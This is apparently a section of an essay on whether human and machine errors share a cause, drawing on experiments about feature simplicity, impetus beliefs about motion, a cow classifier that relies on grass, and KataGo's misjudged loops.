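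### One principle or one word

Human and machine errors might both arise because learners keep the easiest rule that works well enough on the cases they meet. To test this, researchers have to measure how easy a rule is separately from whether the learner chooses it, as Shah's and Hermann's groups did for networks.

Malhotra's experiments allow a similar test with people. When each feature appeared without shape, people learned the colour of the whole figure almost perfectly, learned the size of the patches partly, and did not learn the other two features. When shape was also available, only the colour of the whole figure competed with it. So how easily people learned a feature by itself roughly predicted whether they would use it when shape was present. The same principle can lead a person and a network to opposite choices because they find different features easy to learn, just as the maze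 rats found it easier to smell the paint than to see its colour.

The principle explains the curved tube much less well. The impetus rule is no simpler than Newton's, and a learner that kept the simplest rule consistent with its experience of balls should draw a straight line. To explain the curve, we have to suppose that people rely on something else, such as how runners move or a belief that causes pass on their properties to their effects. Those suggestions may be right, but researchers have not measured their complexity as they have for shape and colour.

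People can also explain why they predict a curved path, whereas a classifier that relies on grass to identify cows produces no explanation of why the two appear together. But some people seem to make up their reasons when asked, so this difference matters less than it would if the reasons guided their behaviour.

The contrast between people and machines may be too coarse. If David Wu's explanation is right, KataGo misjudges loops because it applies a general counting method beyond the cases where it works, which is more like impetus theory than like the cow classifier's reliance on grass. Language models that do arithmetic with many small rules resemble diSessa's students more than they resemble KataGo. Male beetles that court beer bottles make much the same kind of error as the cow classifier.

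Evidence supports a real similarity between human and machine errors in object recognition, where researchers have measured what each learner finds easy and used that to predict its choice. For beliefs about motion, the similarity is still only an analogy. People and networks can both give wrong answers despite having better information, but that alone doesn't show that their errors have the same cause.
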